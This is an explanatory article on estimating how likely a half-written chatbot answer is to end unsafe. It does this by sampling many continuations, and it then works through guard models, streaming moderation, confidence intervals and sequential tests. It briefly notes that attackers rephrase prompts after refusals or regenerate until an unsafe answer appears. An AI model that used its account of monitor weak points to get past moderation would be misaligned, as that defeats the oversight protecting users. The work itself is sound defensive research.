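# Estimating the probability that a partly generated LLM response becomes unsafe by sampling its continuations

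## Judging an answer before it is finished

A large language model (LLM), such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, writes an answer from left to right and never goes back to change a word. Partway through its answer to a risky request, the model can often still go on to refuse, say something harmless, or give instructions that its provider forbids. Researchers estimate the chance of a forbidden ending by having the model finish the same half-written answer many times, labelling each finished version safe or unsafe, and taking the unsafe share. This is a Monte Carlo estimate, which uses repeated random trials in place of a calculation too large to carry out. So far, researchers have used it mainly to train and test the software that checks chatbot answers as they appear on the screen.

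In this literature, a response is "unsafe" if it violates a content policy, typically one covering weapons, crime, self-harm, hate and similar subjects. Policies differ, so the same answer can be unsafe under one provider's policy and acceptable under another's.

### How a model writes

A language model writes an answer one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, and in English most tokens are whole words. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In a simplified example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the token after "So long and thanks for" is "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. The software then samples a token, meaning it draws one at random according to these probabilities, and appends it to the text. If it draws "all", the model computes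 new probabilities for the longer text, and "the" now has a probability of 0.77. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end of the answer.

The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, so "all the" has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The probability of a full answer is a product of hundreds of such factors, and each token drawn changes every factor after it. One unlikely word near the start can therefore make the rest of the answer completely different.

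How often unlikely words turn up depends on a setting called temperature. The model first gives each token a raw score, or logit, $u_i$. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total, and the temperature $\tau$ divides every score before that happens:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(u_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/\tau)}$$

With scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for the four candidate words, Jurafsky and Martin get these probabilities:

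| Next token | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 | τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| the | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| your | 0 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| that | 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

A low temperature makes the model pick the most probable token more often, and a high one makes the token probabilities more equal. As the temperature approaches zero, the model always picks the most probable token. This is called greedy decoding, and in principle it produces the same text every time. Chatbots seldom use it because the text is generic and repetitive.

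A prompt alone does not determine whether a model will refuse it. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) repeatedly gave the same harmful requests to several open models, changing only the temperature and the random seed, the number that fixes the sequence of random draws. For some requests, the outcome varied between refusal, a partial answer with caveats, and full compliance. Outcomes still varied slightly under greedy decoding, which Larsen attributes partly to rounding differences in GPU arithmetic and partly to labelling noise.

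Those runs all started from the prompt, but the same branching happens from any later point in the answer. The prefix is the answer up to a given token, and a continuation is one sampled completion from there to the end. Many papers call a continuation a "rollout". *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) uses the prefix "To build a bomb, first you must" as an illustration. One continuation might be "understand that I can't help with this". Another might say that demolition work requires a licence and describe how contractors apply for one. A third might list materials. A model can give all three some probability.

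### Moderating text as it streams

Providers add a guard model, a separate classifier that screens prompts or answers for unsafe content, instead of relying on the chatbot's own refusals. Most guard models were trained on complete texts, so it is natural to run one on an answer after the last token. But chatbots usually stream their answers, showing the user each piece within moments of generating it. Streaming moderation checks the answer while it is still being generated.

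If the service holds the text back until the guard model has read the whole answer, the user has to wait. If it shows the text immediately, the user may read something harmful before the guard has finished checking, and withdrawing the text afterwards does little good. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) call checking a complete answer full detection, and contrast it with partial detection, where the guard can stop the answer midway.

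Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running language models, lets customers choose between two modes for scanning an answer, as described in AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*. In synchronous mode, the default, the service buffers one or more chunks of the answer and scans them before the user sees them, which adds some delay. In asynchronous mode, it sends chunks immediately and scans them in the background. If the scan finds a problem, the service blocks later chunks, but the earlier ones are already on the user's screen.

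To soften the trade-off, *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a buffer that releases text one sentence at a time. While the chatbot writes the next sentence, the guard model checks the one still hidden in the buffer, so the user should notice a delay only before the first sentence. Checking less often also reduces the guard model's work. For an answer of 400 tokens in 20 sentences, checking every token takes 400 calls to the guard model, checking every sentence takes 20, and checking only at the end takes one.

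OpenAI's developer guide *Streaming API responses* warns that partial answers may be harder to evaluate than whole ones. Li and colleagues attribute part of this difficulty to training guard models only on complete answers, which leads the models to treat a partial answer as complete and tend to flag problems late. According to Yu and colleagues, checking at every token makes the verdicts unstable because single tokens carry so little meaning. Providers nevertheless intervene before answers are finished. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains that classifiers check Claude's answers as they stream, and that when one intervenes, the developer's program receives the stop reason "refusal".

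### Three questions about one prefix

Much of the confusion about partial answers comes from treating three different questions as one. The bomb prefix separates them.

The text so far is not unsafe, because its seven words name a topic but don't help anyone do anything. Boundary detection is the task of finding the first token at which the text already written is unsafe. Kavumba and colleagues note that a boundary detector may well pass this prefix because no explicit violation has appeared. Whether the text so far is unsafe depends only on the words already written, so two people with the same policy could settle it by reading them.

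Before an answer is finished, we can only estimate how likely it is to end up unsafe. Future risk is the probability that an answer continued from a given prefix ends up unsafe. It depends on the model and the sampling temperature as well as the prefix. A model with little safety training might continue unsafely nearly every time, which puts the risk close to 1, while a model that usually turns such openings into refusals might have a risk of a few per cent from the same prefix. Under strict greedy decoding, only one continuation is possible, so the future risk is either 0 or 1.

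An ordinary guard model judges whether a finished answer is unsafe. That question has a yes-or-no answer only once the text is complete. If the sampled continuation is the one about demolition licences, the guard model correctly labels the answer safe, whether the future risk at the seventh word was 0.05 or 0.9.

For this prefix, then, the first two replies could be "no" and "about 0.3", and the third could be "no" or "yes" depending on the draw. Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) argue in *ProbGuard* that a single hard label cannot express what is known early on, because one prefix can lead to both safe and unsafe full answers.

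Confusing these questions leads to practical errors. A developer who wants training data for early warnings might copy a finished answer's unsafe label onto every prefix. Kavumba and colleagues point out that this marks openings such as "I" or "The" as unsafe whenever they begin an unsafe answer. The opposite error is to treat a high future risk as proof that a violation has already occurred. If a service stopped every answer at a risk of 0.3, and that estimate was accurate, seven of every ten answers it stopped would have ended safely. That may be acceptable where the harm is grave, but it is still a decision about how many safe answers to stop. Boundary detection doesn't depend on predicting how an answer will end.

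The two quantities meet once the text crosses the boundary. If the prefix already contains working instructions, a later apology does not remove them, and the finished answer will be unsafe more or less whatever follows. Future risk is then at or near 1. Before that point it can rise and fall with every token, and it does so under a constraint. The risk at a prefix $s$ equals the average of the risks one token later, weighted by how probable each token $w$ is:

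$$r(s) = \sum_w p(w \mid s)\, r(s + w)$$

Suppose that only two tokens can follow "first you must". "Understand" has probability 0.6 and leads to an unsafe ending 5 per cent of the time, while "gather" has probability 0.4 and leads to one 70 per cent of the time. Before the next token is sampled, the risk is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.70 = 0.31. Sampling "understand" lowers it to 0.05 and sampling "gather" raises it to 0.70, although no unsafe word has appeared in either case.

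### Sampling the endings

Calculating future risk exactly would require listing every possible continuation, labelling each one, and adding up the probabilities of the unsafe ones. There are far too many continuations to do this. Even a vocabulary of four tokens allows more than a trillion different 20-token strings, and real vocabularies contain tens of thousands of tokens or more. Kavumba et al. and Huang et al. therefore both use sampling. The procedure has four steps.

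1. Fix the prefix. The prompt and the answer up to the chosen token stay exactly as they are.
2. Sample N continuations. Each starts from the same prefix, uses fresh random draws and runs until the model ends the answer or reaches a length limit. No continuation influences another.
3. Judge each full answer. The judge is the model or person that labels a finished answer safe or unsafe. It reads the prefix and the continuation together, since that is what a user would have read.
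4. Take the share that the judge labelled unsafe.

In symbols, let $J(R)$ be 1 if the judge labels the full answer $R$ unsafe and 0 otherwise. The future risk is the probability that $J(R) = 1$ given the prompt and the prefix, and the estimate from N sampled answers is

$$\hat{r} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} J(R_n)$$

In a hypothetical run, the model writes 16 continuations of "To build a bomb, first you must". Seven turn into refusals. Four stay harmless: two discuss licensing, one recounts the history of mining explosives, and one explains a film's plot. The other five give usable instructions. The judge assigns 0 to the eleven refusals and harmless answers and 1 to the five with instructions, so the estimated probability of an unsafe response is 5/16, or about 0.31.

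Another 16 continuations from the same prefix might easily contain three unsafe answers, or seven. The standard error measures how far an estimate typically falls from the true value because of sampling alone. The judge's mistakes also affect the estimate, and drawing more continuations does not correct them. Some judges return a score between 0 and 1 instead of a label, as the formula in Kavumba and colleagues allows. The average is then no longer strictly the share of unsafe answers, because 16 answers that each score 0.5 give the same average as eight clear violations and eight clean refusals.

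The drawback for a live chatbot is the amount of extra text it has to generate. To estimate the risk at one point in one answer, the service has to generate 16 endings, most of which no user will read, and pass each one to the judge. It would have to repeat this process to estimate the risk at the next token.

The alternative is a single-pass classifier, a guard model that reads the prefix once and scores it without sampling continuations. It can keep up with the response as it is generated. The meaning of its score depends on how its developers trained it. If they trained it on labels for the first unsafe token, it is a boundary detector and should give the bomb prefix a low score. If they trained it to predict how answers end, the same low score may be a serious mistake.

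The share of sampled continuations that end unsafe can itself serve as the training label. StreamGuard, the classifier from Kavumba and colleagues, and ProbGuard, from Huang and colleagues, both learn from such shares. The compute-heavy sampling therefore takes place before deployment, and the live system predicts the share from the prefix alone. Someone still has to check whether the predictions are accurate, for example whether about 31 in 100 continuations of prefixes scored 0.31 end unsafe. One way to do this is to sample continuations of those prefixes.

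## The estimate and its sampling error

In the hypothetical run of 16 continuations of "To build a bomb, first you must", five ended unsafe, so the estimated future risk is about 0.31. The likely error of such an estimate depends only on the true risk and the number of continuations, so a researcher can work it out before generating any text.

### The average of a 0/1 label

Huang and colleagues define future risk as the expected value of the judge's label $J(R)$, meaning its average over every answer the model could produce from the prefix, each weighted by its probability. For a label that can only be 0 or 1, the expected value equals the probability of a 1:

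$$\mathbb{E}[J(R)] = 1 \cdot P(J(R)=1) + 0 \cdot P(J(R)=0) = r$$

Here $r$ is the risk according to the judge, mistakes included.

The estimate $\hat r$ is the average of N such labels. Each label has expected value $r$, so their average does too, which makes the estimate unbiased. An unbiased estimate can still be inaccurate. For example, an estimate from one continuation is unbiased, but it is always 0 or 1.

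The variance measures the spread. It is the average squared distance from the expected value. A label is 1 with probability $r$, at a distance of $1-r$, and 0 with probability $1-r$, at a distance of $r$. Its variance is therefore $r(1-r)^2 + (1-r)r^2$, which simplifies to $r(1-r)$. Averaging N independent labels divides the variance by N, and the standard error is the square root of the result:

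$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat r) = \frac{r(1-r)}{N}, \qquad \mathrm{SE}(\hat r) = \sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{N}}$$

Since $r$ is unknown, the standard error is usually calculated with $\hat r$ instead. For 5 unsafe answers in 16, this gives $\sqrt{0.3125 \times 0.6875 / 16}$, or about 0.12. Halving the error takes four times as many continuations, so 64 would bring it to about 0.06. The standard error is largest when the risk is 0.5, where it is 0.125 for 16 continuations.

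Miller (2024) points out in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that the formula for 0/1 labels tends to overstate the error when a judge returns scores instead of labels. Computing the variance from the scores themselves avoids this.

The formula also requires independent continuations. If a script reuses one random seed for all 16, it may produce 16 copies of the same text, which carry no more information than one. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) mentions less obvious cases. A regenerated ChatGPT answer may depend on earlier ones, and an attacker who rewrites the prompt after each refusal changes the risk from one attempt to the next. Sampling every continuation from the same fixed prefix, with fresh random draws, avoids both problems.

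### Intervals for 5 unsafe answers in 16

A 95% confidence interval is a range computed from the data by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. The textbook version, the Wald interval, extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. For 5 in 16, it runs from 0.09 to 0.54. For 0 in 16, it fails because $\hat r = 0$ makes the standard error zero, which shrinks the interval to the single point 0.

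The Wald interval can also fail with much larger samples. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated that when the true probability is 0.005, the nominal 95% interval contains it 94.5% of the time with 591 trials but only 79.2% of the time with 592. The drop occurs because the interval from a sample with exactly one event extends up to about 2.96/N, which falls just below 0.005 when N is 592. About 15% of samples of that size contain exactly one event.

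The Wilson interval avoids the collapse at zero by using a different standard error for each candidate risk. It contains every value of $r$ that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the estimate, where the standard error is the one that $r$ itself implies. Solving for $r$ gives a quadratic equation with these two solutions, where $z = 1.96$:

$$\frac{\hat r + \dfrac{z^2}{2N} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat r(1-\hat r)}{N} + \dfrac{z^2}{4N^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{N}}$$

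If 5 of 16 continuations are unsafe, the interval runs from 0.14 to 0.56. It extends further above the estimate of 0.31 than below it because the standard error is larger for a true risk of 0.56 (0.124) than for a true risk of 0.14 (0.087).

The Clopper-Pearson interval, often called exact, uses the binomial distribution directly. Its lower limit is the risk at which 5 or more unsafe answers in 16 would occur with probability 0.025, and its upper limit is the risk at which 5 or fewer would. The method guarantees at least 95% coverage at every true risk, so its intervals are wider. The table also includes the Jeffreys interval, a Bayesian method that Brown and colleagues recommend alongside Wilson's.

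| 95% interval | 5 unsafe in 16 | 0 unsafe in 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0.09 to 0.54 | 0 to 0 |
| Wilson | 0.14 to 0.56 | 0 to 0.19 |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.11 to 0.59 | 0 to 0.21 |
| Jeffreys | 0.13 to 0.56 | 0 to 0.14 |

Brown and colleagues advise using Wilson or Jeffreys intervals for samples of 40 or fewer and call the Clopper-Pearson interval "wastefully conservative". Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, reach a similar conclusion from simulated model evaluations. They drew true success rates uniformly between 0 and 1 and generated data sets of 3, 10, 30 and 100 observations. Even with 100 observations, the nominal 95% Wald intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, while Wilson and simple Bayesian intervals came close to 95% coverage at every sample size. Miller recommends Wald-type standard errors for evaluations with many questions,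 but 16 continuations are far too few for that advice to apply.

Wilson's interval can miss the true risk too often when that risk is very low, as it may be for many prefixes from ordinary chatbot traffic. One unsafe answer in 16 gives a lower limit of 0.0111. If the true risk is 0.011, any run with an unsafe answer gives an interval entirely above the true risk, and this happens in 16% of runs. Clopper-Pearson's lower limit for the same count is 0.0016, so its wider interval is worth using for a claim that a prefix carries at least some minimum risk.

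### When every continuation is safe

Suppose all 16 continuations come out safe. The estimate is zero, but a prefix with a risk of 0.1 produces 16 safe continuations in a row with probability $0.9^{16}$, or nearly one time in five. The highest risk that remains plausible is the one at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-r)^N = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r = 1 - 0.05^{1/N}$$

For N = 16 this upper limit is 0.17. It is one-sided, so it allows the full 5% error at the top of the range. The two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval allows 2.5% at each end, so its upper limit is higher, at 0.21.

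The rule of three is a shortcut that gives nearly the same answer. If an event has not occurred in N trials, the 95% upper limit on its probability is roughly 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and $\ln(1-r)$ is close to $-r$ when the risk $r$ is small. The rule gives 0.19 for 16 continuations, which is slightly too high, and 0.01 for 300, where the exact value is 0.0099. Showing with 95% confidence that a risk is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 continuations, all of them safe.

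If continuations are independent, the number of attempts needed to get the first unsafe answer follows a geometric distribution with an average of 1/r. Davidov and colleagues give the example of a well-trained model that answers a prompt unsafely with probability $10^{-6}$. The average wait is then a million attempts, and ten attempts per prompt will almost never produce an unsafe answer. They therefore pool information across prompts to predict a lower limit on the number of attempts for a new prompt. The coverage guarantee, such as 90%, applies to new prompts as a group, not to any particular one.

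### Decisions at a threshold

A service might stop an answer when its estimated risk reaches 0.5, which with 16 continuations means eight or more unsafe endings. An answer with a true risk of 0.4 should continue, but under the binomial distribution it has a 28% chance of being stopped. An answer with a true risk of 0.6 should be stopped, but it has a 14% chance of continuing. The two error rates differ because exactly eight unsafe endings are enough to stop the answer.

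Sampling more continuations quickly reduces errors when the true risk is some distance from the cut-off. If the true risk is 0.4 and the cut-off is 0.5, the chance that the estimate wrongly reaches the cut-off falls from 28% with 16 continuations to about 7% with 64, and to less than 0.1% with 256. If the true risk is 0.49, the decision is close to a coin toss even with 256 continuations. A wrong decision matters little in that case, unless the service treats responses on the two sides of the cut-off very differently.

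Repeated checks make false alarms more likely. Suppose a service samples 16 fresh continuations at each of ten points in an answer, and the true risk is 0.4 at all ten. Each estimate has a 0.716 chance of staying below 0.5, so the chance that at least one reaches 0.5 is $1 - 0.716^{10}$, or 96%. A cut-off that works tolerably for one check can therefore stop nearly every borderline answer when the service applies it at every point.

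Requiring more unsafe endings before stopping a response reduces these false alarms, but it also lets more risky prefixes through. If the service stops only when at least 11 of 16 endings are unsafe, it stops a prefix with a risk of 0.4 only 2% of the time. It stops a prefix with a risk of 0.6 only 33% of the time, down from 86% with the lower threshold.

### Stopping early when the answer is clear

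If the first nine continuations are all safe, the remaining seven cannot bring the unsafe count to eight, so the service can stop sampling and make the same decision it would have made after 16. It can also stop as soon as it has seen eight unsafe endings. With this rule, the service samples about 9.5 continuations on average for a prefix with a risk of 0.05. At a risk of 0.4 the average is 13.6, because it usually takes more continuations to determine the decision.

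A sequential test has no fixed sample size. The best known is the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War. The user picks two risks that the test should tell apart, for example 0.4 and 0.6. After each continuation, the test compares how probable the labels so far would be under each risk. An unsafe ending is 1.5 times as probable under 0.6 as under 0.4, and a safe ending is 1.5 times as probable under 0.4 as under 0.6. The comparison in this example therefore depends only on the difference between the numbers of unsafe and safe endings.

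To keep both error rates below 5%, the likelihood ratio has to reach 19 to 1. Sampling stops when safe endings outnumber unsafe ones by eight, or the reverse, because a lead of seven gives a ratio of only $1.5^7$, about 17, while a lead of eight gives $1.5^8$, about 26. The error rate at true risks of 0.4 and 0.6 is then 3.8%. A fixed sample with the same error rate would need close to 80 continuations for every prefix. The sequential test needs 37 on average at a risk of 0.4 and about nine at 0.05. It is slowest at a risk of exactly 0.5, where it averages 64 continuations and some runs can last far longer, so in practice the number of continuations needs a cap.

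A live system would usually generate continuations in parallel, which limits the saving. It could sample in batches of eight, say, and check after each batch whether to go on.

Stopping early makes the share of unsafe continuations a misleading estimate of the risk. If a researcher samples until the first unsafe continuation and reports one divided by the number of attempts, a true risk of 0.1 produces an average estimate of 0.26, because short runs give very high values. An unsafe continuation on the first attempt, for example, gives an estimate of 1. A related problem arises when a researcher computes an ordinary 95% interval after every continuation and stops once it excludes the cut-off, since each check adds another opportunity for a false result by chance. Sequential tests use stopping boundaries that account for the repeated checks. Davidov and colleagues avoid the issue by fixing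 each prompt's sampling limit before generation begins, because adjusting it in response to the outputs would invalidate their guarantee.

### Tempering a small sample

Sixteen safe continuations don't make a risk of exactly zero believable. Bayesian statistics handles this by starting with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each possible risk is before sampling, and updating it with the results. A convenient choice is the Beta distribution, a family of curves over the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters. Beta(1, 1) is flat and treats all risks as equally plausible. After $k$ unsafe endings in N, the updated distribution, or posterior, is

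$$\mathrm{Beta}(1 + k,\; 1 + N - k), \qquad \text{with mean } \frac{k+1}{N+2}$$

The flat prior has the same effect on the mean as adding one unsafe and one safe continuation to the sample. With 16 continuations, it raises the estimate from 0 to 0.056 when none are unsafe, and from 0.31 to 0.33 when five are. For five unsafe continuations, the middle 95% of the posterior runs from 0.14 to 0.56, the same as the Wilson interval to two decimals.

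The posterior also gives the probability that the true risk exceeds a cut-off. For a cut-off of 0.5, this probability is 7% after 5 unsafe endings in 16 and 93% after 11. A service can stop an answer when this probability exceeds a chosen limit, instead of comparing the estimate with 0.5.

A stronger prior changes the estimate more. If past prefixes had an average risk of 0.05, a researcher might start from Beta(1, 19), which counts as much as 20 earlier continuations, one of them unsafe. With 5 unsafe continuations out of 16, the estimate then drops to 0.17. That may be sensible for another prefix from the same traffic, but past traffic is a poor guide to a jailbreak attempt. Bowyer and colleagues use flat priors so that the error bars reflect the data and not earlier beliefs, and the same caution seems right for safety estimates.

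Tempering makes less sense when the estimates serve as soft targets for training a classifier. Huang and colleagues use the raw average of the judge's outputs, so a prefix with 16 safe continuations can receive a target of zero. Under their loss function, the best prediction for a group of indistinguishable prefixes is the average of their targets, and the sampling errors in raw shares tend to cancel in that average. Tempering with a flat prior pulls the shares towards 0.5, and the classifier would learn this bias.

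### Small risks need large samples

An error of 0.01 hardly matters when the risk is 0.3, but it swamps a risk of 0.001. For small risks the useful measure is the relative error $\varepsilon$, the standard error divided by the risk. Setting $\sqrt{r(1-r)/N}$ equal to $\varepsilon r$ and solving for N gives

$$N = \frac{1-r}{r\,\varepsilon^2}$$

| Future risk | N for a relative error of 50% | N for a relative error of 10% | Chance that 16 continuations are all safe |
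|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 36 | 900 | 19% |
| 0.01 | 396 | 9,900 | 85% |
| 0.001 | 3,996 | 99,900 | 98% |
| 0.0001 | 39,996 | 999,900 | 99.8% |
| 0.00001 | 399,996 | 9,999,900 | 99.98% |

When the risk is ten times lower, reaching the same relative error takes about ten times as many continuations, because precision depends on the number of unsafe endings in the sample. The expected number of unsafe endings is $N$ times the risk, or $(1-r)/\varepsilon^2$, so a relative error of 10% corresponds to roughly 100 unsafe endings and a relative error of 50% to about four, however rare they are.

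Measuring small risks this way soon takes too much compute. Huang and colleagues limit each continuation to 512 tokens. At that length, measuring a risk of 0.00001 to within 10% could require about five billion tokens for a single prefix. Importance sampling, which generates unsafe continuations more often and then corrects the estimate to account for this, can reduce the number of tokens needed.

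Small samples can still identify high risks. With 16 continuations, a prefix with a 0.9 probability of becoming unsafe will almost never give the same result as one with a probability of 0.001. Prefixes at 0.001 and 0.00001 nearly always will, since both usually produce 16 safe continuations. Yet a million answers from prefixes at 0.001 would include about 1,000 unsafe ones, compared with about ten at 0.00001.

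### One prefix or an average over many

The calculations so far concern the risk of a single prefix. A provider may instead want the average risk over many prefixes, for example to compare two versions of a chatbot. For this average, the best way to allocate the sampling budget is different.

Suppose a researcher draws M prefixes at random, samples N continuations of each and averages the M estimates. This average varies for two reasons. Another draw would pick different prefixes, some riskier than others, and each prefix's estimate has its own sampling error. The law of total variance separates the two sources:

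$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{V_{\text{between}}}{M} + \frac{V_{\text{within}}}{MN}$$

$V_{\text{between}}$ is the variance of the true risks across prefixes. $V_{\text{within}}$ is the average of $r(1-r)$, the variance of a single label from a given prefix. More continuations per prefix reduce only the second term, while more prefixes reduce both.

With a fixed total of $T = MN$ continuations, the variance becomes

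$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{N\,V_{\text{between}} + V_{\text{within}}}{T}$$

It grows with N whenever prefixes differ in risk, so it is best to sample one continuation (N = 1) from each of as many prefixes as the budget allows. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) contains the same derivation for a measure of the distance between two language models, where one response per prompt is again optimal as long as new prompts use no extra budget.

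The size of the advantage depends on how much the risks differ between prefixes. The next table compares three ways of dividing 1,600 continuations for two hypothetical sets of prefixes. In the "even" set, risks are spread uniformly from 0 to 1, which gives a $V_{\text{between}}$ of 1/12 and a $V_{\text{within}}$ of 1/6. In the "split" set, 90% of prefixes have a risk of 0.02 and the other 10% have a risk of 0.9.

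| Continuations per prefix | Number of prefixes | Standard error, even set | Standard error, split set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,600 | 0.013 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 400 | 0.018 | 0.014 |
| 16 | 100 | 0.031 | 0.027 |

Sampling 16 continuations per prefix instead of one multiplies the variance by 6 in the even set and by almost 12 in the split set. Once a prefix is known to be very risky or very safe, further continuations mostly repeat the same result, while a new prefix might belong to the other group.

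If people have to write the prompts by hand, preparing a new prefix may cost as much as sampling $c$ continuations. The most efficient number of continuations per prefix is then about $\sqrt{c\,V_{\text{within}}/V_{\text{between}}}$. For the even set, this means sampling ten from each prefix if a new prefix costs as much as 50 continuations. A fixed benchmark is the extreme case, because no new prefixes can be added. Miller works through the uniform example for questions in such a benchmark. Sampling two answers per question cuts the variance by a third and sampling four cuts it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds.

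Miller also warns against treating repeated answers to one question as independent observations. With 100 prefixes from the even set and 16 continuations of each, the formula for 1,600 independent labels gives a standard error of 0.013, but the true figure is 0.031. The correct method is to compute one share per prefix and take the standard error across the 100 shares.

A researcher also needs averages over prefixes to test a single-pass classifier's calibration. To check a score of 0.31, the researcher can collect 1,000 prefixes that received that score and sample one continuation of each. If the prefixes' average risk is 0.31, the share of unsafe continuations will usually fall between 0.28 and 0.34. This is true whether every prefix has a risk of 0.31 or half have no risk and the other half have a risk of 0.62. The researcher can distinguish these cases by sampling a second continuation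 of each prefix, because both continuations would end unsafe for about 10% of the prefixes in the first case and about 19% in the second.

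## How many continuations are enough, and where in the response

Huang and colleagues chose 16 continuations per prefix after a small experiment. They had Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, write the first ten tokens of its answers to prompts from the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. They estimated each prefix's future risk from 128 continuations and checked how closely estimates from 8, 16, 32 and 64 continuations matched that estimate.

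### Testing the binomial formula

The root-mean-square error (RMSE) in the table is the square root of the average squared difference from the reference. A decision changes when the smaller sample moves a prefix across the cut-off between safe and unsafe. Huang and colleagues report both measures. We calculated the last two columns from their published errors, using the variance formula for 0/1 labels.

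| Continuations | RMSE | Decisions changed | Implied average r(1−r) if samples are subsets | Implied average r(1−r) if samples are separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.101 | 5.6% | 0.088 | 0.077 |
| 16 | 0.071 | 3.6% | 0.092 | 0.072 |
| 32 | 0.046 | 2.8% | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 64 | 0.025 | 0.8% | 0.083 | 0.028 |

Let $V$ be the average of $r(1-r)$ across the prefixes. If the researchers took the smaller sample of $n$ continuations from the 128, the two estimates share part of their sampling error, and the expected squared gap between them is $V(1/n - 1/128)$. If they generated the smaller sample separately, the errors are independent and the expected squared gap is $V(1/n + 1/128)$. All four rows use the same prefixes, so $V$ should be the same in each. The first formula gives a $V$ of about 0.09 in every row. With the second, $V$ would shrink by almost two thirds between the first row and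 the last, so the smaller samples were almost certainly subsets of the 128.

This makes the smaller samples look more accurate than they are. The reference has its own standard error of $\sqrt{0.09/128}$, or about 0.027, and the 64-continuation sample cannot differ much from the reference because it makes up half of it. The typical error relative to the true risk would be 0.106 with 8 continuations, 0.075 with 16, 0.053 with 32 and 0.038 with 64. The last figure is about 1.5 times the published 0.025.

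Huang and colleagues stop at 16 continuations because 32 take twice the compute and lower the RMSE by only 0.025. But each doubling divides the error against the true risk by the same factor, about 1.4, so the data show no natural stopping point. Sixteen continuations are reasonable for producing soft targets, but they give only weak support for a statement about one prefix.

### Why so few decisions changed

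An error of 0.07 changes only 3.6% of decisions because most prefixes have risks far from the cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.5, a prefix with a risk of 0.05 has less than a one-in-a-million chance of producing at least eight unsafe endings in 16. The chance is 0.7% at a risk of 0.2 and 7% at 0.3, compared with the 28% calculated earlier for a risk of 0.4. Decisions therefore rarely change for prefixes with risks near 0 or 1.

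The two published measures together suggest that many prefixes have a risk close to 0 or 1 and a minority have a risk in the middle. If every prefix had a risk of 0.1, the average of $r(1-r)$ would be 0.09, as observed, but almost no decision would change. If the risks were spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average would be 0.17 and nearly 10% of decisions would change with 16 continuations. The real set seems to lie between these two cases.

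The percentages of changed decisions are rough. All four are multiples of 0.4, which would fit a test on 250 prefixes. If so, decisions changed for 14, 9, 7 and 2 prefixes, and the apparent improvement from 32 to 64 continuations is a difference of five prefixes.

Another model or set of prompts could need more continuations. If every prefix in a set were borderline, with a risk near 0.5, the typical error with 16 continuations would be 0.125 instead of 0.075, and decisions would change far more often. A low rate of changed decisions on ordinary prompts therefore doesn't show how well 16 continuations work for prompts that lead to borderline prefixes.

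### Averages and worst cases

Researchers were sampling many continuations of one text before chatbots became common. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) collected 100,000 sentences from web pages, cut each in half, and had language models continue each first half 25 times. They scored each continuation with Perspective API, a commercial toxicity detector. People wrote these prefixes, and the models were not trained as chat assistants, but the sampling step is the same as the one used to estimate future risk.

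The researchers, however, summarised the 25 scores in two other ways. They calculated the "expected maximum toxicity" by taking the highest score for each prompt and averaging these maxima over the prompts. They also measured the share of prompts with at least one continuation scoring 0.5 or more. For GPT-2 on non-toxic prompts, the expected maximum was 0.51 and the share was 48%.

Unlike a mean, both measures grow with the number of continuations, because an extra continuation can raise the maximum but never lower it. When GPT-2 wrote without a prompt, its expected maximum was 0.44 over 25 texts and 0.65 over 100.

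The same arithmetic applies to the second measure. If a prompt produces a toxic continuation with probability $r$, at least one of $k$ continuations is toxic with probability $1-(1-r)^k$. Under the simplifying assumption that all non-toxic prompts carry the same risk, GPT-2's 48% corresponds to a risk of about 2.6% per continuation. At that risk, 12% of prompts would produce at least one toxic continuation in 5 samples and 93% would in 100, while the mean share of toxic continuations would stay at 2.6%.

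Comparing worst cases therefore requires equal sample sizes. The Stanford group AIMS warns in its *RealToxicityPrompts* that results from the HELM leaderboard, which used 5 continuations per prompt, are not directly comparable with the original results. Gehman and colleagues also had unequal sample sizes in their own tests of ways to make GPT-2 less toxic. For one method, PPLM, they sampled only 10 continuations per prompt because each took 14 seconds, compared with 0.2 seconds for ordinary GPT-2. PPLM had some of the best scores, but a smaller sample would by itself lower the maximum.

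The worst case is still the right measure when a user can regenerate until an unsafe answer appears. *GLaM* (2021), which also used 25 continuations per prompt, reports that even prompts with low toxicity were very likely to yield at least one continuation that most reviewers would call toxic. It also says that one toxic suggestion in 100 would be a serious problem for many applications. Future risk is a mean, which is the right measure for one answer shown to one user.

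### How often a repeated answer gets a different verdict

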